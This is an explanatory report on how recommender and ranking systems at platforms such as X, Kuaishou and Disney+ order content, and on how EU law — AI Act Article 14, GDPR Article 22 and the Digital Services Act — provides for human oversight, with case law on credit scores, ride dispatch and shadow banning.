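# Human oversight of rankings and recommendations: what it can mean and how it can be done

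## How is a ranking made, and what in it could a person review?

A ranking system is software that takes a large collection of things, such as web pages, videos, job applications or medical scans, and puts some or all of them in order for someone to look at. Search engines, streaming services, social networks and recruitment software depend on them. The ordered list a system produces, whether search results, recommendations or a feed, is its *ranked output*.

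A ranking can determine who gets a job interview and what millions of people read in a day, so legislators have asked for human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. People usually picture this as a person checking an output before it affects anyone. How well that picture fits a ranking depends on how the ranking is made and what in it a person could check.

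### How the order comes about

Large systems build a ranking in steps, mainly because the most accurate models are too slow to run on every item while the user waits. The first step gathers candidates. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, a lightweight model picks 8,000 videos from a library of roughly 100 million, and further models cut these to 3,000, 500, 120, 10 and finally 6. In *RecFlow* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues logged this process for some 42,000 users over 37 days. Nearly 89% of the 82 million videos in their records were never shown to anyone in the sample. The social network X, formerly Twitter, starts with fewer candidates. Its 2025 code gathers about 1,700 posts per visit, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from other accounts (Bekavac and Mayer, *A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026).

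Next, a more precise model scores each candidate by predicting what the user would do with it. In the notes accompanying its published code, X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions, including the probability that the user will like the post, reply to it, share it, or block its author. According to *DRanker* (2026), the model behind the Disney+ homepage predicts an engagement score and an expected length of engagement for each title. All of these predictions are about the user's behaviour, and none measures whether a post is accurate.

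Several predictions do not yet make an order, so the system has to fuse them into one number. Kuaishou's shopping service does this too, as *OneMall* (2026) describes. X uses a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

where $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of an action and $w_i$ is the weight that X gives it. Actions such as blocking or reporting have negative weights. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, put the most striking one in the headline: copying a link counts forty times as much as a like. A blog post that works through the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the August weights as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, and corrects a common misreading. The weights multiply predicted probabilities and have nothing to do with how many likes a post already has.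 Part of the reason that rare actions carry large weights is that their probabilities are so small.

Someone at the company chooses the weights, and that choice can change the order of posts. Suppose a user has a 12% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 2%. If only these two actions count, with a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, A scores 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.12, so B goes first. With a reply weight of 3, A would score 0.09 and B 0.08, so A would go first, even though the posts and the user are the same.

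The system then adjusts the scores. According to the same blog post, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, which stops one busy account from filling the page. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts with labels such as spam or gore. *E2E-GRec* (2025) notes that companies elsewhere in the industry also bring in fairness and revenue at this late stage. The models, weights, filters and adjustments together make up the *ranking rule*, the whole procedure that turns inputs into an order.

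X's August code selects 50 posts, displays 35, and keeps the other 15 to replace any that the last filters remove. An *impression* is one showing of one item to one person.

The system then learns from how people respond. Disney+ retrains its model frequently during the week on records of what people did on the service. This creates a feedback loop with a known flaw. People can respond only to what they saw, which was mostly what the previous model put near the top, so a video that starts low produces little data that could move it up. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) calls this effect of position the most prominent driver of the feedback loop. At Kuaishou, the early-stage models must evaluate thousands of videos per request, but only a handful of those ever yield a response to learn from.

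### Why a small difference in score matters

People look at the top of a list more than the rest. *Internet Advertising* (2012), a review of the field, describes a 2005 eye-tracking study in which users scanned a page of search results from top to bottom with decreasing interest. This may have been only because the best results were at the top. To separate position from quality, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, shuffled some of the recommendation lists in two services for academic literature. The first place drew 53% more clicks in one service, and 87% more in the other, than it would have if position made no difference.

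An entry's *exposure* is the attention it is expected to get, given the positions in which it appears. *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings* (2024) calculates that, under one standard model of how attention drops with position, the fifth place gets 39% of the attention the first place gets. Such models are approximations, and the actual drop will differ between a phone screen and a recruiter's spreadsheet.

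*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates the effect of such a curve with an invented example of six applicants for a software job. Three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men first. The groups' average scores differ by 0.03, but under the paper's attention curve the women receive about 45% less exposure than the men. (The paper gives 30%, which does not match its own formula.) A footnote adds that the 0.03 gap could itself come from 3% of employers being biased against women. Sorting by score would then greatly reduce the women's visibility to all employers because of the bias of a few.

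Even when scores are perfectly accurate, two equally good applicants cannot both be ranked first, and the one ranked second will get less attention. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes one response, which is to check whether each entry's total attention is in proportion to its relevance. This check requires adding up attention over a series of rankings, because a single list cannot settle the question.

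### Queues, shortlists and feeds

How much position matters also depends on what happens to the entries at the bottom.

In a *complete queue*, such as emergency calls or a radiologist's worklist, someone eventually deals with every entry, and the order affects only how long each one waits. Such a ranking can therefore do harm only through delay. If a radiologist has 40 scans to read at ten minutes each, the last one waits six and a half hours. If the software ranks a scan showing a brain bleed last, the radiologist will still read it competently, but possibly too late to help the patient.

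A *shortlist* has a cut-off, below which nobody in practice looks. The cut-off may be set by policy, or it may just be where the recruiter stopped scrolling. Recruitment software typically works this way. As *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out, matching applicants to a job produces an ordered list, not a separate yes or no for each person. An employer who invites the top ten out of 300 treats the eleventh applicant the same as the last. The harm is exclusion, and it is hard to detect because the employer never finds out how the eleventh would have done.

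A *feed* is a personalised stream that the system produces anew for each user and each visit, with no natural end. One item in it seldom matters much. Damage can come from accumulation, when a user sees the same kind of material day after day, or from skew, when the system gives some speakers or views more prominence than others across the whole population. The Kuaishou records contain about 38.2 million showings, or about 900 per user over 37 days, which is 24 a day.

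One kind of ranking can turn into another as circumstances change. A complete queue becomes a shortlist on any day when there is more work than staff can handle, because the entries at the bottom carry over and new arrivals with higher scores are placed ahead of them. The organisation may still call it a queue long afterwards.

### What a person could review

The smallest unit a person could review is one placement, meaning one item's position in the ranking for one person. A moderator who looks only at content would pass the brain scan in fortieth place, because nothing is wrong with the scan itself. To see that it is misplaced, the reviewer needs to know its position and what is ranked ahead of it.

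A list can be faulty even when each placement in it is defensible. Singh and Joachims give an invented example of image results for the query "CEO" in which men outnumber women by far more than they do among actual CEOs. Every picture shows a chief executive, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time has no reason to object to any. The reviewer would find the fault only by counting the men and women. To review a shortlist, the reviewer would also need the names below the cut-off, since the worst mistake may be leaving someone out.

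The next unit is the sequence of items one person sees over time. If one item in ten in a feed promotes extreme dieting, a page of ten looks varied enough, but a user who sees 50 items a day will see about 150 such items in a month. For a user recovering from an eating disorder, that monthly count is what matters. The safeguards in X's published pipeline would do little to reduce it. The penalty for repeated authors compares candidates only within a single request, and the filter for posts already seen removes repeats of the same post but not new posts on the same theme.

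Some faults do not show even in a complete record of what one person saw. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for users who did not. A user's history would show many posts from paying authors, each of them plausible, but not where those posts would have ranked without the multiplier. Someone reading the ranking rule could have found the multiplier in a few lines. More generally, Franck and Peitz (2026) write in *Recommendation Power* that users and businesses on platforms often cannot observe whether an item is prominent because it is relevant or because somebody paid.

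The rule has since become harder to read. In the 2025 code, those multipliers are gone or sit in parts that no longer run. Whether the author has a paid checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but the release does not include the model. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore establish that the checkmark enters the ranking, but not how much it counts or even whether it raises or lowers a post's rank. X's release of August 2026 was far fuller and, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, lets outsiders run parts of the system. That helps, but a learned model has no line of code that a reviewer could identify as the boost. X's notes from May 2026 describe replacing "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", the parts a person could read, with one large model.

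A sound rule can still rank individual items wrongly. A reviewer might approve every weight in a hospital's triage software and still not know that it gave one scan the wrong priority.

### The arithmetic of scale

A person can sometimes check every item in a ranking. Reviewing three hundred job applications at two minutes each takes ten hours, which is a reasonable amount of time for an employer to spend on filling an important job.

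A feed is much harder to review in full. If a service has 10 million users who each see 50 items a day, it produces 500 million impressions a day. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each can check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so full review would need about 174,000 reviewers working every day. Fifty items may be high, but at Kuaishou's 24 a day the service would still need more than 80,000 reviewers. Ten seconds is also short for deciding whether an item belonged in that place for that person, and the estimate leaves out the items the system rejected. On Kuaishou's counts, 8,000 videos enter the later stages for every 6 that come out, so a reviewer who also had to look at the rejected candidates would have over a thousand times as much work.

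All that labour would still go into the smallest unit, where the "CEO" page and the paid multiplier do not show up.

The ranking rule is small by comparison. X's August code has about sixty weights, few enough for one person to read, but they change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, commenting on Twitter's 2023 release, noted that platforms tend to change their weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated the published file once. Frequent changes seem to have continued. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an outside reader who follows each release, counts four changes between August and early December 2026 to the weight for a predicted "not interested", which went from −43.2 to −55.72. Over the same months, the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708.

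## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require, and which rankings does it cover?

Article 14 requires the *provider* of an AI system to design it so that people can oversee it. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The article contains no general duty to review outputs one by one, so a service does not breach it merely by producing more outputs than anyone could read. It applies only to *high-risk systems*, the classes of AI system subject to the Act's strictest duties, and most feeds are not among them.

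### What the text requires

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives this text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. Because the paragraph refers to risks rather than wrong outputs, it can cover harm that comes from a list as a whole.

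Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the *deployer* (the body that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. In recruitment software, a built-in measure might be a screen that also shows the applicants below the cut-off. A measure for the deployer might be to read some of those applications every month.

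Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. It concerns the *overseer*, the person to whom the deployer assigns the task of human oversight. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
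- (b) stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output or to accept it automatically;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available tools and methods;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

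The article does not mention rankings, but point (b) specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which fairly describes software that ranks applicants for a recruiter. Points (c) and (d) depend on the word "output", and Article 14 does not explain what the output is when the system produces a list. If it is the whole list, a recruiter overrides it by discarding the list. If each placement is an output, the recruiter can override one by moving an applicant from 40th place to 5th, which also moves 35 other people down a place. It is harder to say whether anyone could do the same for a feed.

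Only paragraph 5 requires people to confirm individual outputs. The legislators evidently knew how to require this check, but they did so for only one class of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

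The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority is the demanding requirement, because a junior recruiter who may not depart from the software's list does not have it. Deployers may organise their own resources, and Article 26 sets no ratio of overseers to outputs, so one well-trained person could in principle oversee software that ranks 100,000 applications a year.

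Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that its use presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help to identify faults that show up only over a series of rankings. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A job applicant should learn that software was involved, though this duty does not require the employer to tell the applicant where they ranked.

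### When the duties begin

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

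European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Act presumes that a system which conforms to these standards complies with the corresponding requirements, but providers cannot yet rely on such a standard for human oversight.

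The Omnibus also clarifies that a provider can keep supplying an older model without meeting the new rules if it lawfully put at least one unit of that model on the market before they apply and the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, but the preamble does not settle whether retraining or a new weight counts as one. Providers of recruitment software will need to know this if their software changes as often as the systems of Disney+ and X do.

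The same regulation softened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent.

### Which rankings are high-risk

The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page, includes "recommendations" among the possible outputs, along with predictions, content and decisions. Software that recommends films can therefore be an AI system under the Act, but this alone does not bring it under Article 14.

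A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Software that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans would probably qualify this way, as a medical device. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and democratic processes. A ranking that meets neither condition is not high-risk, even if it can do serious harm.

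The most detailed reading of that list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The final version is due by the end of the year, but the Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December. The guidelines will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading. The draft also covers only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on how to comply is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

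Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider defines it. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so in the Commission's view a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be circular to exempt a system because its provider promised that oversight.

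The table shows how the Commission's draft treats ten ranked outputs.

| Ranked output | Kind | Class in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, ranked for a recruiter | Shortlist | High-risk |
| Self-employed service providers, ranked for customers on a platform | Shortlist | High-risk |
| Vacancies that an employment agency's system suggests to jobseekers | Shortlist | High-risk |
| Vacancies ranked by a tool that the jobseeker controls | Shortlist | Not high-risk |
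| Job advertisements targeted at particular social media users | Feed | High-risk |
| Job advertisements placed only by the content of the web page | Feed | Not high-risk |
| Emergency calls, ranked by urgency | Complete queue | High-risk |
| Medical appointments | Complete queue | Not high-risk |
| Political advertisements targeted at potential voters | Feed | High-risk |
| General recommendations that include political content | Feed | Not high-risk |

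**Recruitment.** Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission reads it broadly in its draft guidance. A system is covered if it "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for example by putting some applicants ahead of others, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. One example is a tool that gives recruiters a list of the "top 5 candidates". The Commission classes it as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Another example is an online platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need a task done. The order affects who gets work, even though the platform resembles ordinary product search. Point 4(b), on managing workers, similarly covers software that ranks outside lawyers by their response times and ratings to assign work.

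An employment agency's system that ranks jobs for a jobseeker is high-risk, but a tool that jobseekers use on their own to rank jobs is not, because it operates outside the employer's control and the recruitment process. A commercial job board that recommends vacancies to its users and charges employers for more prominent listings would fall somewhere between these examples.

Annex III includes **job advertisements** because their placement determines who hears about a vacancy. The Commission would class their targeting as high-risk if it uses profiling, meaningfully affects access to jobs, or could lead to discrimination. Advertising that only promotes the employer as a good place to work does not count, because it concerns no actual vacancy. On a social media page, a high-risk system can therefore choose the job advertisement while an ordinary one chooses the posts around it. The Commission's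 AI Office would supervise such systems on the largest platforms, since it now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems integrated into them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

**Emergencies.** Point 5(d) covers the evaluation of emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services, and the triage of emergency patients. One of the European Commission's examples is software that listens to calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to those that seem life-threatening. This system is high-risk even though the call-taker decides whether to move a call up. The Commission exempts a system that interprets wildfire or flood risk in advance to help decide where to station firefighters, partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. That reasoning is slightly at odds with the rule that adding a human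 does not change whether a system is high-risk. According to the draft, human involvement can help to show that a task is merely preparatory, but cannot exempt a system by itself. Providers will not always find this distinction easy to apply.

**Elections.** Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. These include apps that match voters with parties and systems that deliver political ads, including "specialised recommender systems" used for that purpose. The point does not cover general recommender systems. The Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions by recommending political content, but reasons that a system must be directed at influencing votes and not "merely be incidentally capable of it".

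That line depends heavily on what the provider says the system is for. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy asks the Commission to state that the exclusion does not protect recommenders tuned to amplify or suppress electoral content. The request seems reasonable, because a platform that boosted one party's posts would be unlikely to describe this as the purpose of its feed.

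### The feeds that Parliament wanted to include

Article 14 nearly covered large social media feeds, whatever their purpose. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that added to Annex III the systems very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. "Very large" was defined as in the Digital Services Act, the EU's separate law on online platforms, which sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Coverage would have depended on the platform's size and type, without any need to prove an intention to influence anything.

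The final Act, negotiated by Parliament and the Council, does not include this use. The part of Annex III where Parliament had placed it now covers only the administration of justice and, in point 8(b), elections. The feeds remain subject to the Digital Services Act. Article 14 therefore excludes most of the rankings with the largest audiences, although it covers a small firm's ranked list of job applicants.

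### The exemptions, and why profiling removes them

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the official wording, which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies where the system is intended to do one of four things:

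- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary of the Omnibus by the law firm Steptoe, reports that registration remains mandatory but now requires less information.

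Few rankings will qualify for the exemption. The European Commission accepts that software is doing a narrow procedural task when it sorts school applications by the grade applied for or files documents into fixed folders. Giving the material a score or rank that bears on the decision is not a narrow procedural task, because it involves a judgement about what matters. For the same reason, a system that organises CVs into a searchable database can be exempt, but one that also puts the best matches first would probably not be. Providers cannot avoid this by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision about someone as one system. This would apply to a ranking system that gathers, scores and filters candidates in separate stages.

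An Annex III system that profiles people "shall always be considered to be high-risk", even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, interests or behaviour. Ranking job applicants by suitability is profiling almost by definition, and ranking emergency patients by their predicted condition probably is too.

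*From Categorical to Contextual* (Nannini, 2025) argues that this produces a "profiling paradox". The GDPR defines profiling broadly to give people rights over their data, and Nannini objects that the AI Act uses the same definition to measure how dangerous a system's influence is. A recommender that helps jobseekers find openings they would have missed gets the same treatment as one that reinforces discriminatory hiring. Nannini also expects the rule to burden small firms more than large ones and to push providers towards systems that avoid profiling, even if those are more opaque.

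As an alternative, Nannini proposes that courts judge whether a recommender poses a significant risk by four factors:

- *decisional weight*: whether the recommendation merely informs a choice or effectively determines the outcome;
- *reversibility*: how easily people can undo a decision that it influenced;
- *transparency*: whether users can understand how the system arrives at its recommendations, and see and correct its picture of their preferences;
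- *user agency*: whether they can adjust, ignore or replace the recommendations.

Strength on one factor could make up for weakness on another, and the weights could vary by field. Nannini applies the test to two cases. A university's course recommender might not pose a significant risk even though it profiles students, because they can consult the full catalogue, ignore the suggestions, and change courses early in the term. Software that filters job applications before a recruiter sees them does badly on every factor. It controls who gets considered, applicants cannot recover a missed job, the method is usually secret, and applicants cannot override the result.

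The test separates these two cases sensibly, but the argument around it has problems. Profiling removes an exemption only for systems whose use is already listed in Annex III, so it does not make the music recommender that Nannini contrasts with a credit scorer high-risk. The course recommender may be unaffected too, since the education uses in Annex III concern things such as admission, evaluating learning and monitoring students, not suggesting courses. The incentive to avoid profiling also looks weak for rankings. A provider that stopped profiling would still have to meet one of the four conditions for the exemption, and on the Commission's reading most rankings that evaluate people or their applications would not meet any of them.

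It is also doubtful that a court could adopt the test. The profiling rule applies "notwithstanding" the clause about significant risk, which leaves little room to exempt a profiling system because its risk is low. Article 6 lets the European Commission change the four conditions but not the profiling rule, so the change Nannini wants would probably need new legislation. The Commission's draft, by contrast, provides for no separate assessment of risk beyond the conditions.

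Nannini also argues that the risks of recommender systems are mostly collective, such as polarisation or manipulation at scale, while the Act's requirements for high-risk systems suit decisions about individuals. The four factors do not really fix this, because they too concern how a recommendation affects one person's choices. A feed could do well on all four, with clear explanations and an easy way to switch it off, and still give one group's posts far less exposure than another's across the whole population.

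## When does a place in a ranking count as a decision about someone?

Article 14 puts duties on the companies that build ranking systems but gives no rights to the people those systems rank. Under an older legal model, a person can object to a decision a computer has made about them and have a human review the case. EU law has had such a rule since 1995, now Article 22 of the GDPR. The rule suits a refused loan well enough, but a job applicant ranked 40th can use it only if that place in the ranking counts as a decision.

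### The tests in Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers usually describe this as two tests, one about the lack of human involvement and one about the seriousness of the effect. In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) adds a third test, that there must be a "decision".

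The court reads the right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

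The effect on the person must be serious. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that put most targeted advertising below the threshold, though repeated advertisements for high-interest loans might cross it if they reach someone in financial trouble. A single item in a feed would rarely cross it.

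The same guidelines require human involvement to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A person who approves whatever the software proposes does not count. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is deciding by itself. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

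The human in Article 22 has a different job from the overseer in Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a person as a gate if no output can be produced without their contribution, and as a switch if they can stop or change a process that would otherwise run by itself. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a gate, while Article 14 requires a switch.

A recruiter who picks ten people from a ranked list decides on those ten invitations. But if the recruiter never opened the file in 40th place, no person assessed that applicant. The recruiter chose how many files to read, but that choice had nothing to do with this applicant. Baum and Laux leave open whether a ranking is legally a decision, and the EU Court of Justice has apparently not ruled on a shortlist.

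### Two reforms

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. The new wording would have started with the conditions under which a decision *may* be fully automated. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

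Several member states also disliked the change. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition. The text the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May restores the right not to be subject to such decisions but widens the exception for contracts. An organisation could rely on that exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

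That clause matters for shortlists. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, but an employer with 300 can read them all in ten hours and would struggle to argue that automation is necessary. Under the May wording, the fact that a person could have done the work would no longer count against the employer.

None of this is law, so the old Article 22 still applies. Rijo (2026) reported on 25 October, in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, that the member states had agreed their position four days earlier but the European Parliament had none, and negotiations cannot begin without one. A draft by two of Parliament's committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus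 draft report* (2026).

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the result. The test of significance is essentially the same. The main change is that the general prohibition now covers only decisions based on sensitive data. Other significant decisions may be fully automated if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

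### A score that others rely on

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether the score itself was a decision.

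The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation. It found the effect significant because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in applicants' protection. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

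A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the score became a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. By the same reasoning, whether a ranking is a decision would depend on how people use it. If recruiters at one firm almost never open a file below 20th place, the ranking plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. At another firm, where recruiters read every file, the same ranking would not be a decision. But both firms would have a high-risk system under the AI Act, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. An applicant making the SCHUFA argument would need the employer's records of which files the recruiters opened.

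The analogy is imperfect because a rank depends on the other applicants, while SCHUFA's score described one person's chance of repaying, regardless of who else wanted a loan. An applicant with the same score of 0.77 for two vacancies might rank fifth for one and 40th for the other. The court was also worried about a gap between two organisations, which doesn't exist when an employer runs its own ranking software. In that case, the better argument is simply that nobody read the applicant's file.

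### Drivers waiting for work

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with rankings more directly in three judgments of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers had brought the cases in the Netherlands, where both companies had their European base.

In one case, Uber closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees had reviewed the evidence. The court was not persuaded that the employees' role had been much more than symbolic, and treated the closures as automated decisions.

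In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how the companies used their data to allocate rides and set fares. Uber's dispatch system matches groups of nearby drivers and passengers, and Ola used earnings profiles and a "fraud probability score". A lower court had found that Uber's matching did not affect drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The appeal court disagreed because allocation and pricing affect what drivers earn. It ordered the companies to explain the main factors and how they used them, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse altogether.

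Dispatch resembles a shortlist with room for only one driver. Missing one £10 fare matters far less than being refused a loan, but a driver who loses 5% of 100 such fares a week earns £50 less each week, or £2,600 less over a year. The ruling makes most sense if we measure the effect of allocation over many rides. Read that way, it would be a useful precedent for other rankings that cause harm through repetition, although the court was dealing with people's livelihoods and might reason differently about what someone sees in a feed.

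### Demotion and ordinary ranking

On a social network, the person with a grievance is often the author of a post that few people see. The Digital Services Act gives authors some rights that do not depend on Article 22. Article 17 of the Act requires a service to give the author specific reasons if it restricts a post's visibility because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. This expressly includes demotion, or moving the post down. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to offer a free complaint procedure, and they may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Authors can then take the dispute to an independent body.

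None of this applies to ordinary ranking. A platform must describe the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, but it does not have to explain a low position to the author. Which treatment applies depends on why the post ranks low, regardless of how far down it ends up.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X, tested these rules after criticising, in October 2023, a proposed EU law on detecting child sexual abuse material. Other users told him that his account no longer appeared in X's search suggestions. X sent him a general statement of policy a month later. In January 2024, X's representative wrote to him that his post had triggered a temporary restriction on his account, and that X had lifted the restriction after finding that the post broke no rule (letter quoted in Amsterdam District Court, 2024).

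Mekić represented himself in two cases. In the first, under the Digital Services Act, X argued that removal from search suggestions was not a restriction that needed reasons, and that explaining every such measure would be disproportionate. According to Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, the judge easily rejected the first argument, and rejected the second because Article 17 contains no such general exception. X should have given its reasons without being asked. The court also found a breach of contract and awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had claimed. His followers were a small fraction of X's roughly 64 million users, so being discoverable by everyone else was an important part of the service he paid for.

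The second case relied on the GDPR. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision behind the restriction, including the factors it used and any "reputation scores" and labels attached to his account, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. The court based the order on Article 22 and the related right to information, so it evidently regarded a temporary loss of visibility as a significant automated decision. A court in Ghent, Belgium, had reached a similar conclusion about Meta. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that the court found Meta had not disclosed the existence, logic or consequences of its automated decision-making. Leerssen reports that the court awarded €27,279.03 in damages to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament.

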